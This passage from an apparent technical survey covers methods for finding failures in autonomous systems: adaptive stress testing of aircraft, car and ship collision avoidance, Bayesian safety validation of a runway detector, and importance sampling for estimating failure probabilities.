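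Lee and colleagues also compared the tree search with plain random sampling on a laptop, giving both the same computing time on 100 two-aircraft encounters. The tree search found more near-collisions when given more time, while random sampling found none at any of the time limits they tried.

Most of the two-aircraft failures had more than one cause, and many depended on timing. In one, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilots reacted. By then, the aircraft ordered to climb was below the other and climbed towards it, and an order to reverse came too late. Other failures involved fast turns combined with steep descents, pilots who initially flew against their orders, or an aircraft in level flight that suddenly swerved vertically towards another.

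Some of these failures were even rarer in reality than in the model, because the simulator left out the warnings that ACAS X gives pilots about nearby traffic well before it orders a manoeuvre. These warnings make sudden swerves less likely. The developers could also have made the system intervene earlier, but it would then have issued more unnecessary alerts.

The reported densities are hard to compare. The altitude-crossing encounter lasted 36 seconds and had a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. A 48-second encounter with a fast turn and a steep descent had a density 12 times higher, but this doesn't show that it is more common, because its density is a product of more factors. Both figures also leave out how often aircraft get into the starting positions.

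In encounters between three aircraft, the search exposed a problem in the design itself. ACAS X coordinates manoeuvres in pairs, with one aircraft going up and the other down. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from the other two normally stays level while they fly around it. In several failures, all three received conflicting messages and got the same vertical instruction, so they kept closing in without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it.

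The older system, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), was the baseline in the differential tests. The search kept the ten best paths from each of 2,700 starting positions. It found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS failed. Lee and colleagues call the 39 per cent increase from 28 to 39 reassuring, but paths from the same start can be variations on one failure. It is better to count starting positions, which gives 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. If the two systems were equally easy to break, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in 20. The random simulations are stronger evidence. In them, ACAS X reduced the near-collision probability by 17 to 54 per cent, depending on the set of encounters.

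The differential search better shows how the systems differ. ACAS X alerts later than TCAS to avoid unnecessary warnings, and this sometimes left too little time when an aircraft was climbing or descending at more than 70 feet per second. In one TCAS failure, TCAS issued its orders just as the aircraft crossed in altitude, and its reversals also came too late, so the aircraft crossed three times before coming too close. The study contributed to the certification case for ACAS X, which the aviation standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018.

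### Training a neural network as the adversary

Tree search starts from scratch for each new encounter. *Deep reinforcement learning* trains a neural network, called a *policy*, to choose disturbances. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) compared the two methods on a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The adversary controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors.

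| Scene | Tree search: simulator steps | Reward | Reward without sensor noise | Neural network: simulator steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the lane's centre | 4.9 million | −131 | −71 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m from the lane's centre | 18,500 | −38 | −15 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 16.1 million | −161 | −104 | 1 million | −52 |

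Koren and colleagues state that the network needed less than one per cent of the steps that tree search did. However, they had multiplied the tree-search counts by 100 to represent the number needed for confidence in the results. The network needed 6 to 16 times fewer steps in two scenes and about 43 times more in the other, according to the table's averages for single runs. The tree-search counts also include only the steps up to the first collision, and only the network had access to the state of the simulation.

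The network's paths had better rewards in all three scenes. Much of the difference came from small sensor errors that the tree search could not set to zero, because it could only choose seeds. But the reward exaggerates the effect of small errors. Each step adds −log(1 + M) to the reward, where M is the disturbance's distance from the average in standard deviations. For normally distributed disturbances, the log-likelihood falls by M²/2. An error of 0.1 standard deviations at each of 100 steps therefore lowers the reward by 9.5 but the log-likelihood by only 0.5.

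The same formula can also favor a less likely failure. Suppose that one disturbance of four standard deviations causes a collision, and so do four disturbances of one standard deviation each. The four small disturbances are about 400 times more likely, but the reward subtracts 2.8 for them and only 1.6 for the large one. Testers who know p can avoid this error by using its logarithm directly.

Both methods depend on the miss distance to guide them before they find a failure. To test searching without it, Koren and Kochenderfer adapted *Go-Explore*, an algorithm for video games in which rewards are rare. Go-Explore stores promising points from earlier runs, returns to one by replaying the disturbances that led to it, and explores from there with random disturbances. Their version treats two points as the same if they have the same step number and roughly the same latest disturbance. This needs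 no access to the state, but can merge situations in which the pedestrian is in quite different places.

When the reward included the miss distance and the starting position was easy, all three methods found collisions, and the neural network found the most likely one. Without the miss distance, the network found none within its 100 training rounds. With 50 steps, tree search did better than Go-Explore, but with 100 steps only Go-Explore found collisions.

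Koren and Kochenderfer then applied the *backward algorithm* to each failure. It trains a network to finish the failing run from its last step, then from the second-to-last, and so on back to the beginning. At each stage the network can find a more likely way to fail. This improved the results of all three methods, but some of the improvement may come from the additional simulation, because each training round used a batch ten times as large as in the original search.

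The backward algorithm can also reduce the computation needed to search for failures in a detailed simulator. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) describes searching in a simple simulator first, then using the failures found there as starting points in a detailed one. Some of these failures exist only because the simple simulator is inaccurate. For the others, the algorithm learns to adjust the disturbances until the detailed simulation fails too. The method has no starting point for failures that happen only in the detailed simulator.

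### Ships

Sitorus and colleagues apply the approach to a simulated ship with an automatic collision-avoidance system. The adversary steers two other ships by giving each up to five new waypoints, with turns of at most 30 degrees. The collision-avoidance system reacts only to the ship it rates most dangerous, which is a known weakness, and it responds by halving the throttle and turning to starboard.

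Part of the simulation's state is hidden, so Sitorus and colleagues used a *recurrent* policy, a neural network with a memory of earlier observations. They trained this policy and two policies without memory five times each, for ten million decisions per run, and counted how many of 100 traffic situations each policy could turn into a collision.

| Policy | Mean collisions in 100 situations | Range over five trainings | Mean training time |
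|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (recurrent PPO) | 66.8 | 64–69 | 5.4 days |
| Without memory (PPO) | 65.2 | 58–71 | 6.0 days |
| Without memory (SAC) | 51.8 | 43–57 | 7.1 days |

The recurrent policy was more consistent, but its lead of 1.6 over PPO is too small to show that memory helps, given how much PPO's results varied. The policies were also tested on the same 100 situations used in training, so the scores don't show how well they handle new traffic. In some situations, a collision was impossible, for example when the other ships were too slow to reach the tested one. SAC, the weakest policy on average, caused a collision in one situation where the other two didn't, by making a much sharper turn.

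Sitorus and colleagues then changed the system to turn to port instead of starboard. A recurrent adversary policy that had caused 68 collisions with the original version caused only 19 with the new one. After ten million more training decisions, divided between the two versions, it caused 55 with each. A tester who used only the original policy might have concluded that turning to port was much safer, but much of the drop occurred because that policy had been trained against the starboard version. A fair comparison needs an adversary trained on both versions.

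These collisions are not the most likely ones under p(x). The reward penalises sudden changes of course and encourages the other ships to head for an interception, but it does not model how often real ships move this way. The study is therefore closer to falsification with a preference for smooth courses.

### Finding the same failure repeatedly

A search for the single best path is unlikely to report more than one kind of failure. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) observed in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that adaptive stress testing tends to find the same types of failure repeatedly, often ones the system could not have avoided. When they added knowledge about driving to the search, it found a larger and more varied set of failures.

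The pedestrian-crossing tests had the same problem. In two of the three scenes, the pedestrian was to blame for the collision, so the results didn't help the engineers improve the car. Only the scene with the pedestrian four metres away revealed a fault in the car, which ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road. Koren and colleagues suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible. This requires a formal definition of blame, and O'Kelly and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a consistent one.

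The differential search is another way to set aside unavoidable failures. If TCAS succeeds in an encounter where ACAS X fails, the failure was probably avoidable, although the two simulations may have drawn different disturbances after the systems gave different orders. The method misses any avoidable failure that both systems share.

Testers can also start the search from many different positions, as Lee and colleagues did, and group the failures afterwards. This produces a wider variety of failures but doesn't guarantee finding every kind. Other algorithms sample many failures according to their likelihood instead of searching for the most likely one.

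In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren and colleagues defend searching for a single path on the grounds that every other failure is at most as likely, so the path's probability is an upper bound on the others. This holds only if the search has found the true maximum, and they acknowledge that it can settle on a local one. Even a correct bound applies to each path separately, not to the total probability of failure. If the most likely failing path has a probability of one in a million and 10,000 others are each half as likely, the system fails about once in 200 runs.

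## Learning a map of the failure region: Bayesian safety validation

Adaptive stress testing finds individual failing paths, but an engineer learns little from them about the conditions in between. When a test point has only a few numbers, testers can instead build a map that predicts whether the system fails at each point in the design space. They can also use the map to look for likely failures and estimate the failure probability.

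Structural engineers have used such maps since the 2000s. Liu, Cao and Cheung (2020) describe two well-known methods, EGRA and AK-MCS, in *An efficient surrogate-aided importance sampling framework for reliability analysis*. Both fit a surrogate model to the performance function g and run the next test where the prediction is uncertain and close to zero. Both methods need the value of g, so they don't suit a system that reports only whether it failed. Liu and colleagues criticise both rules for choosing the next test because they ignore that some parts of the failure boundary are far more likely than others.

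*Bayesian safety validation* needs only a pass or fail result from each run and takes likelihood into account. Moss and colleagues developed it at Stanford University and Xwing, a company that was preparing an autonomous cargo aircraft for certification. They designed it for simulations that are too slow to run many thousands of times.

### Gaussian processes

The surrogate model is a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions. Let z(x) be an unknown quantity that varies over the design space. Before any tests, the model gives z(x) a normal distribution at every point, with mean zero and the same standard deviation s everywhere. Values at nearby points are correlated, and a formula called the *kernel* sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. Moss and colleagues use

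k(x, x′) = s² exp(−|x − x′| / ℓ),

with s and ℓ both about 0.9. Two points 0.1 apart then have a correlation of 0.90, and two points 3 apart have a correlation of 0.04.

Each test fixes z at one point, and the rules of conditional probability give a new mean and standard deviation everywhere else. After a single test with the result z₁, the values at distance d from it are

mean = z₁ exp(−d/ℓ)

standard deviation = s √(1 − exp(−2d/ℓ)).

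At the test point itself, the mean equals the result and the standard deviation is zero. Far away, both return to their values before the test. With n tests the calculation has the same logic but uses matrices:

mean = k(x, X) K⁻¹ z

variance = k(x, x) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x).

Here X is the list of test points, z is the list of results, and K is the n × n table of kernel values between pairs of test points. The second formula does not include z, so as long as the kernel's settings stay fixed, the model's uncertainty depends only on where the tests were.

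### From pass and fail to a map

A Gaussian process can take any value, while a test result is either 0 (pass) or 1 (fail). Moss and colleagues connect the two with the *logit*, which stretches probabilities over the whole number line:

logit(y) = ln(y / (1 − y)).

The logits of 0 and 1 are infinite, so the method first shifts the results to ε and 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01, the logit is about −4.6 for a pass and +4.6 for a failure. The method fits the Gaussian process to these logits. It then applies the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), to the mean and reverses the shift, which gives f̂(x), the predicted probability that the system fails at x.

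Suppose a braking car has one uncertain input, the sensor delay u, in standard deviations from its average. The car has passed a test at u = 0 and failed one at u = 4. (The example is invented.) The map then looks like this, with σ̂ for the standard deviation of the Gaussian process:

| u | −2 | 0 (pass) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (fail) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f̂ | 0.37 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1 |
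| σ̂ | 0.90 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0 |

The predicted boundary, where f̂ = 0.5, lies halfway between the pass and the failure. At u = −2, f̂ is still 0.37, even though no failure is nearby. This is because the mean of z returns to zero away from the tests, and z = 0 corresponds to a failure probability of 0.5. Unexplored conditions therefore have predicted failure probabilities similar to those near a boundary.

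The values of f̂ between the tests are not calibrated probabilities. With the same tests, lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.001 drops the value at u = 1 from 0.20 to 0.11. The boundary does not move, because changing ε multiplies every z by the same factor without changing its sign. The final estimate of the failure probability uses only the boundary, so this change does not affect it.

### Choosing the next three tests

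An *acquisition function* is a formula that uses a surrogate model to choose the next test. Bayesian safety validation uses three, and each iteration runs one test chosen by each.

The first looks for conditions that are uncertain and likely:

x₁ maximises σ̂(x) · p(x)^(1/(αt)),

where t is the number of the iteration and α is a constant. Since σ̂ ignores the results, this choice spreads tests over the design space whether or not the system has failed nearby.

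The second refines the boundary:

x₂ maximises [f̂(x)(1 − f̂(x)) + λσ̂(x)] · p(x)^(1/(αt)), with λ = 0.1.

The product f̂(1 − f̂) is the derivative of the logistic function. It peaks at 0.25 when f̂ = 0.5 and falls to zero as f̂ approaches 0 or 1. It is also the variance of a pass/fail outcome that fails with probability f̂, so the rule favors tests whose results are hardest to predict. Buckingham and colleagues arrived at nearly the same rule for designing components with failure probabilities as low as 10⁻⁸. They multiply this variance by the density p but omit the fading exponent and the uncertainty bonus.

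The third draws a test at random from the conditions that the map counts as failures, in proportion to their likelihood:

x₃ is drawn from p(x), restricted to points where f̂(x) + λσ̂(x) ≥ 0.5.

If the map predicts no failures at all, the method draws from f̂ + λσ̂ instead.

The exponent 1/(αt) makes the first two choices concentrate on likely conditions early and cover the rest later. Suppose one condition is 10,000 times more likely than another. With α = 1, its weight is 10,000 times the other's in the first iteration, 10 times in the fourth, 2.5 times in the tenth and 1.1 times in the hundredth. In the third choice, p(x) keeps its full weight throughout.

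In the sensor-delay example, the predicted boundary is at u = 2, but the boundary rule picks a test at 0.9 in the first iteration because shorter delays are so much more common. With the same map and the weight used in the tenth iteration, it picks 1.7. The third rule draws mostly from delays above 1.7. If the design space runs from −5 to 5, nearly one in five of its draws falls below −2.3, where the uncertainty bonus is large enough for untested conditions to count as failures.

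After running the three tests, the method refits the Gaussian process to all results and starts the next iteration. T iterations use 3T tests.

### Reading off the three tasks

For falsification, the tester lists every test that failed. The most likely failure is the one on that list with the highest p(x). Both results come from real runs of the system, so neither can contain a false alarm from the surrogate.

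The failure probability comes from the map. For a system with two inputs, Moss and colleagues lay a grid of 500 × 500 points over the design space, mark those where f̂ is at least 0.5, and compute

P(fail) ≈ (sum of p over the marked points) / (sum of p over all points).

The paper describes this weighted count as a special case of importance sampling. The count needs no further runs of the system, so any error in the map directly affects the estimate.

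The method reports the most likely failure among the points it tested, and a more likely one may lie between them. The reported density is therefore a lower bound on the true maximum. The size of the gap is easy to check on one of the test problems, named Representative, in which the system fails when

(x₁ + 2x₂ − 7)² + (2x₁ + x₂ − 5)² ≤ 200.

The most likely failure lies near (−3.1, 0.4) and has a density of 6.9 × 10⁻⁸. The best failure the method reported after 999 tests had a density of 5.8 × 10⁻⁸, about 16 per cent lower. On another problem, Mixture, the gap was less than one per cent. A tester can close most of the gap with a few extra runs by testing the most likely point that the map marks as failing and bisecting from there towards safe conditions.

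### Problems with known answers

Moss and colleagues used three problems with two inputs each. The Representative problem has one large failure region, shaped like the one they had seen in the runway detector. Squares has two separate square regions, one less likely than the other, and Mixture has three smooth regions.

They first compared the method with random sampling from p and with *population Monte Carlo*, which repeatedly shifts its sampling distribution towards failures. Each of these used 252,500 tests per repetition. Bayesian safety validation converged to an accurate estimate in fewer than 1,000 tests on every problem, and in closer to 100 on Representative and Squares. Random sampling found no failures on Representative, which is unsurprising because a second-order approximation puts the failure probability there at about four in 100 million.

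A fairer way to evaluate the three acquisition functions is to keep the Gaussian process and the final calculation the same and change only how the 999 tests are chosen. Latin hypercube and Sobol designs are standard ways of spreading points evenly. The table gives the density of the most likely failure found and the relative error of the failure probability.

| Tests chosen by | Representative | Squares | Mixture |
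|---|---|---|---|
| Latin hypercube | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸; 45% | 0.0019; 24% | 0.035; 10% |
| Sobol sequence | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸; 51% | 0.0014; 27% | 0.037; 0.8% |
| Regular grid | 5.6 × 10⁻⁸; 58% | 0.0020; 26% | 0.035; 0.3% |
| Uniform random points | 4.0 × 10⁻⁸; 26% | 0.0009; 17% | 0.036; 5% |
| Bayesian safety validation | 5.8 × 10⁻⁸; 0.7% | 0.0025; 0.7% | 0.038; 0.1% |

On the Representative problem, the map from the Sobol design classified 99.1 per cent of the design space correctly, but its estimate of the failure probability was wrong by half. The few misclassified points were on the likely part of the boundary, where nearly all the failure probability lies and where Bayesian safety validation put its tests. On the Mixture problem, where the system fails close to the most common conditions, a plain grid did almost as well as Bayesian safety validation. The comparison had only three repetitions, too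 few to separate errors of 0.3 and 0.1 per cent.

To find out what each acquisition function contributes, Moss and colleagues ran every combination on Squares, with 90 tests and five repetitions:

| Choices used | Share of tests that failed | Density of most likely failure | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 4% | 0.0003 | 4.4% |
| Boundary | 41% | 0.0003 | 94% |
| Predicted failures | 71% | 0.0019 | 22% |
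| Uncertainty and boundary | 19% | 0.0021 | 18% |
| Boundary and predicted failures | 44% | 0.0020 | 25% |
| Uncertainty and predicted failures | 32% | 0.0017 | 10% |
| All three | 30% | 0.0024 | 3.6% |

Using all three choices found the most likely failure and gave the smallest error. Refining the boundary alone gave the worst estimate, probably because the search found the less likely square and kept tracing its edge. Looking for uncertainty alone was nearly as accurate as the full method, with an error of 4.4 per cent against 3.6, and with five repetitions that difference may be chance. But the best failure it found was eight times less likely than the full method's. On this problem, the other two choices add little to the estimate of the failure probability, but a tester needs them to find the most likely failure.

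### When the same test can pass or fail

Some simulators contain randomness that the tester does not control, so the failure region has no sharp boundary. Moss and colleagues tried the method on LightDark, a standard problem in decision-making under uncertainty. An agent moves along a line and must stop within one unit of the origin, but it can measure its position accurately only near a lit area ten units away. The only input is the agent's starting position.

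For such systems, the method draws its tests at random from the acquisition functions instead of testing at their maxima. It then estimates the failure probability from the test results rather than from the map, weighting each result to correct for how it chose the test.

In the harder version, the agent fails if it never stops. Random sampling with 100,000 runs gave a reference failure probability of 4.1 × 10⁻⁴, which is uncertain by about 16 per cent because only 41 runs failed. About nine per cent of the runs chosen by Bayesian safety validation failed, about 200 times the share under random sampling, and its estimate varied less than random sampling's for the same number of runs. In an easier version with a failure probability of 0.15, the method found more failures than random sampling but its estimate was no better.

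### The runway detector

The main case study is a prototype runway detector from Xwing. A neural network receives an image from a camera in the aircraft's nose and marks the corners of the runway and a box around it. The aircraft would use these to work out its position during an automatic landing. A failure is an image in which the network fails to detect the runway.

Searching over images directly would mean millions of inputs, one for each pixel value. Moss and colleagues searched over two numbers and had the flight simulator X-Plane draw the image for each pair:

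- The *glide slope*, the angle of the descent towards the runway, ranged from 1 to 7 degrees. The operational model is a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5.
- The distance to the runway ranged from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. The operational model is the upper half of a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation 1, so short distances have the most weight.

The simulator also allowed approaches that would be dangerous to fly. The method ran 999 tests over 333 iterations. The detector failed 571 of them, whereas the same number of random samples from p would be expected to produce about six failures. The failures formed several separate regions. The estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³ and had settled after just over 400 tests. Random sampling would need about 17,000 tests to measure a probability of this size to within ten per cent.

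The most likely failure had a probability density of 0.02 per degree per nautical mile, about 1/32 of the density of the most common approach. On a normal three-degree slope, the density falls to this level about 2.6 nautical miles from the runway. Close to the runway, it falls to this level at a slope of about 1.7 or 4.3 degrees. The most likely failure is therefore an unusual approach but not an extreme one. The 0.02 can't be compared with the failure probability of 0.0058 because it is a density.

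The failure probability applies to a single image, but an aircraft takes many images during one approach. Successive images look almost the same, so a detector that misses the runway in one may well miss it in the next. The share of landings in which the aircraft loses sight of the runway could be higher or lower than the per-image probability, depending on how many misses in a row the rest of the system can tolerate.

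Moss and colleagues chose the two distributions by judgement and stress that both results depend heavily on them. An engineer with better records of how aircraft approach can update the distributions and use the map to recompute the weighted count from the same 999 tests in seconds. The new answer is reliable only if the tests covered the conditions that are likely under the updated distributions, which is another reason to let the weight on p(x) fade. The detector may also behave differently on real images than on those used in the tests, so Moss and colleagues suggest flying a selection of the safe test points and comparing the results.

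A Chinese study, *基于贝叶斯优化的机载智能避让系统安全性评估* ("Safety assessment of an airborne intelligent avoidance system based on Bayesian optimisation"), applies the same general approach to an avoidance system that includes a module trained by reinforcement learning. It reports that, with few samples, the approach gives more detailed failure boundaries and more precise failure probabilities than uniform or random sampling.

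### Beyond two inputs

The grid and the Gaussian process both make the method hard to use on larger problems. With 500 grid points per input, two inputs need 250,000 predictions, three need 125 million and four need 62.5 billion. Fitting the Gaussian process requires inverting the table K, which takes time proportional to n³, so doubling the number of tests makes each refit about eight times slower. The kernel also measures distance the same way for every input. If the distance to the runway were in feet, a fixed ℓ of 0.9 would make any two tests uncorrelated, and the Gaussian process would learn almost nothing.

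In *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates*, Booth and Renganathan (2024) avoid the grid by drawing millions of points from p and counting how many the surrogate predicts to fail. They also found that refining the boundary soon stops improving the estimate. On a problem with two inputs and a budget of 150 tests, this happened after about 100 tests.

Their method therefore refines the boundary only until two successive updates of the failure probability are smaller than the sampling error, checking after every ten tests. It then uses the remaining tests on the drawn points whose predictions are most uncertain, and replaces those predictions with real results. In 30 repetitions on four problems with two to six inputs, switching did better than continuing to refine the boundary on three problems and matched it on the one with two inputs.

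Booth and Renganathan then applied the method to an aircraft wing section with seven uncertain inputs, where one simulation takes nearly half an hour. They defined failure as lift less than three times the drag. Two runs with different starting points, each using 500 simulations, gave failure probabilities of 3.37 × 10⁻⁴ and 3.43 × 10⁻⁴. This shows that the method is consistent, but both runs could have overlooked the same failure region.

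They also found that a surrogate trained only on points drawn from p does badly, because nearly all such points are safe and far from the boundary. A few tests in very unlikely conditions anchored the model. This supports the fading weight in Bayesian safety validation, whose later tests might otherwise seem wasteful.

Other methods reduce the number of inputs that the surrogate has to handle at once:

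- Li, Liao and Chen (2025), in *A Kriging-HDMR-based surrogate model with sample pool-free active learning strategy*, assemble the surrogate from many small ones, each with only a few inputs.
- *A new gradient-free active subspace estimation method* (2026) looks for a few combinations of inputs that account for most of the variation in the output.
- Gao and Karniadakis (2026), in *Proposal-Guided Greedy Surrogate Refinement for PDE-Driven High-Dimensional Rare-Event Estimation*, replace the Gaussian process with a neural network that first compresses the inputs, and refine it only where an adaptive sampling method is finding failures.

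Gaussian processes can sometimes handle many inputs. In *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis*, Yeh (2026) tested them (engineers call them Kriging surrogates) on problems with up to 100 inputs. On one smooth function with 100 inputs, the better methods estimated the failure probability to within about 1.2 per cent from 1,100 runs.

Most of this progress does not carry over directly to pass/fail systems. The methods of Yeh and of Booth and Renganathan use a real-valued output, which gives far more information per test than a pass or fail. Booth and Renganathan's method also requires a repeated test to give the same result. However, *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) found that when a simulator's output jumps, models trained only on which side of the boundary each test fell reconstructed the boundary better than models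 trained on the output values.

### Failure regions missing from the map

The surrogate's map of the failure region can be wrong without any sign of it. Yeh compared ways of choosing the next test, keeping the surrogate, starting tests and stopping rule the same and repeating each comparison 20 times. Some of the problems had four separate failure regions with known probabilities. In 198 runs, the surrogate got the probability of at least one region wrong by more than a factor of two, and in all of these runs the estimate of the total failure probability was too low.

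The estimates are usually too low because a failure region that the surrogate has missed contributes too little to the sum, and the regions it has found rarely compensate. In 17 of these runs, the result met the stopping rule even though the estimate was only 38 to 89 per cent of the true value. The rule relies on the surrogate's uncertainty, which can be low where its predictions are wrong.

On three problems, each with several failure regions, a gradient-based optimiser that picked one test at a time missed at least one region in 59 of 60 runs. Picking tests from a large random sample drawn from p, as AK-MCS does, missed regions much less often.

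Yeh also found a conflict between searching for the most likely failure and estimating the failure probability. In experiments on a 23-bar truss, three optimisers maximised a formula that combines uncertainty about the boundary with the density p. Because they maximised it well, they placed their tests very close to the design point, at a median distance of 0.4 to 0.8. The surrogate then classified failing conditions further away as safe, and the typical estimate from one optimiser, CMA-ES, was only 31 per cent of the true failure probability. Choosing tests from a random sample instead gave a median distance of 3.5 and a typical estimate within one per cent of the true probability.

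Yeh noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, but two follow-up analyses supported it. In one, adding a single test chosen from the random sample corrected more of the error than adding the point the formula ranked highest, in all five repetitions examined. The formula keeps p at full weight throughout. Bayesian safety validation gradually lowers that weight and chooses one test in three for uncertainty alone, which should reduce the crowding, but Yeh's comparison did not include this method.

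A tester would also like to know how far off the map's estimate might be. *Algorithms and Scientific Software for Quasi-Monte Carlo, Fast Gaussian Process Regression* (2025) derives intervals for the failure probability that hold with guaranteed confidence if the simulator's output behaves like a random draw from the Gaussian process. A pass/fail output does not meet this condition because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary. The survey *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) still lists monitoring surrogate error and sampling error together as an open problem.

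The tester can check the map without relying on the surrogate by drawing new points from p, keeping those that the map marks as safe, and running them. If none fails, the 3/N limit for random testing applies to the probability of the failures that the map has missed. For the runway detector, 1,000 tests without a failure would limit this probability to 0.3 per cent, half of the estimated failure probability. Limiting it to a tenth of the estimate would take about 5,200 tests, five times as many as Moss and colleagues used to build the map.

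## From failures to a failure probability

*Importance sampling* estimates the failure probability directly from test runs, without a surrogate map. The tester draws test points from a distribution under which the system fails often, then weights each failure to correct for the change in distribution.

### Weighting the tests

The distribution that the tests come from is the *proposal distribution*, q(x). The failure probability is the integral of p(x) over all failing inputs, and multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves it unchanged:

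P(fail) = ∫ 1{f(x) ∉ ψ} p(x) dx = ∫ 1{f(x) ∉ ψ} [p(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx.

The last integral is an average over draws from q. The tester can therefore draw N test points from q, run them and compute

P(fail) ≈ (1/N) Σ 1{f(xᵢ) ∉ ψ} w(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

In the crossing example with 32 failing conditions, the parked van appears four times in a million approaches. If the tester makes it appear once in 100 runs, each collision in those runs counts as 0.0004 of a collision. The estimate is right on average for any q that gives some probability to every failure possible under p, but its variance depends heavily on q.

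The ideal proposal is the operational model restricted to failures:

q*(x) = p(x)/P(fail) if x fails, and 0 otherwise.

Under q*, every run fails and every weight equals P(fail), so a single run gives the exact answer. At the crossing, q* would draw the parked van in 12 per cent of runs, each of the thirty dusk conditions in 3 per cent, and the sprinter in 0.3 per cent. Testers cannot use this proposal directly, because its formula contains the unknown probability and they would already have to know which inputs fail, but it is a target for practical methods. The most likely failure is the highest point of q*, so it is a natural place to start sampling.

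### Sampling around the most likely failure

In the braking example, the car hits the pedestrian when u₁ + 2u₂ ≥ 7, where u₁ is walking speed and u₂ is sensor delay, both in standard deviations above average. The most likely failure is (1.4, 2.8), at a distance β = 3.13 from average conditions, and the failure probability is 8.7 × 10⁻⁴.

For the proposal, the tester moves the bell curve from the origin to (1.4, 2.8) without changing its spread. The weight is then

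w(u) = exp(4.9 − 1.4u₁ − 2.8u₂).

Half of all runs now fail. A failure on the boundary has a weight of 0.0074, and more severe failures have smaller weights.

The relative error of an estimate from N runs is √(V/N), where V is the variance of one run's contribution divided by P(fail)². For plain sampling V is (1 − P)/P, or about 1,145. For the shifted proposal it is

V = exp(β²) Φ(−2β)/Φ(−β)² − 1 ≈ 3.5.

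With 1,000 shifted runs, the relative error is therefore about 6 per cent, compared with 107 per cent for plain sampling. Plain sampling would need about 325 times as many runs to reach the same error. The advantage of shifted sampling grows as failures get rarer. If β were 6, the car would fail about once in a billion approaches, and 1,000 shifted runs would still give a relative error of 8 per cent.

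### A second failure region

Now suppose the car's tracking software also discards anyone who walks very slowly, so the car fails when u₁ ≤ −3.2 as well. Under the walking speeds assumed earlier, this means a pedestrian moving at 0.76 metres a second or less. This region has a probability of 6.9 × 10⁻⁴, which raises the total failure probability to 1.56 × 10⁻³.

A tester who knows only about (1.4, 2.8) and samples around it will almost certainly miss the slow pedestrians, because the shifted proposal draws one about twice in a million runs. From 1,000 runs without one, the tester estimates the failure probability at 8.7 × 10⁻⁴ and calculates an error of 6 per cent from the spread of the weights. The estimate is 44 per cent too low, but nothing in the results shows this.

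The formula is still right on average, but only because of rare, very large overestimates. About one experiment in 475 includes a run with a slow pedestrian. That run typically has a weight of about 6, which pushes the estimate to more than four times the true value. Reaching a true relative error of 10 per cent would take about 27 billion runs with this proposal, compared with 64,000 with plain sampling.

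Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*. Their system has one standard normal input and fails above γ or below −kγ, with k between 0 and 3, and the tester samples around γ. As γ grows, the true relative error grows exponentially, while the error the tester calculates from the runs stays moderate with high probability. The danger is somewhat narrower than the theorem suggests, because when k is well above 1, the region below −kγ holds almost none of the failure probability, and an estimate that ignores it is nearly correct. The problem is serious when the overlooked region is about as close to average conditions as the known one, or closer.

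One remedy is to sample around both points. Before each run the tester picks (1.4, 2.8) or (−3.2, 0) at random and draws from a bell curve centred there. The density q(u) in the weight is the average of the two curves. With 1,000 runs the relative error for the whole failure probability is again about 6 per cent.

*Dominating points* make this idea precise. For standard normal inputs, a tester can find them as follows:

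1. Take the failing point a nearest the origin.
2. Draw the line (or flat surface) through a at right angles to the direction from the origin, and set aside every failure beyond it.
3. If any failures remain, take the nearest of those and repeat.

In the example, the line through (1.4, 2.8) is the failure boundary, so it excludes every failure with a fast pedestrian or a long delay, and the nearest remaining failure is (−3.2, 0). Arief and colleagues state the theorem that a mixture of bell curves around all the dominating points is efficient, under conditions on how the failure region divides among them. Efficient means that the number of runs needed for a given relative error grows only as a power of log(1/P), whereas in plain sampling it grows in proportion to 1/P.

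If the failure region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two failures contains only failures, one dominating point is enough. A system that fails whenever its inputs are more than a fixed distance from average has infinitely many, because every point at that distance is a dominating point. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) extends the definition of a dominating point from normal inputs to most distributions whose extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast.

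A tester who isn't sure they have found every failure region can limit the resulting error by drawing a tenth of the runs from p. No weight can then exceed 10. In the example, the tester would need about 280,000 runs instead of 27 billion for an error of 10 per cent, even without knowing about the slow pedestrians. The missing region can still go unnoticed, because in a test of 1,000 runs, the hundred drawn from p have only a 7 per cent chance of including one of its failures.

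### The cross-entropy method

Testers of a black box usually have to find a proposal by running the system. The *cross-entropy method* starts from the operational model and moves it towards the failures in stages. El Masri, Morio and Simatos (2020), in *Improvement of the cross-entropy method in high dimension for failure probability estimation*, describe it for normal inputs:

1. Draw N test points from the current proposal, run them and sort them by robustness.
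2. Set a temporary limit so that the worst tenth of the runs count as failures.
3. Weight those runs by p/q and compute their mean and covariance, which describes how widely the inputs vary and how they vary together.
4. Use the bell curve with that mean and covariance as the next proposal.
5. Repeat until the temporary limit reaches the real one, then estimate the failure probability from the last batch.

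The weights in step 3 keep the proposal close to what is likely under p. Without them, the proposal would shift toward the most severe failures.

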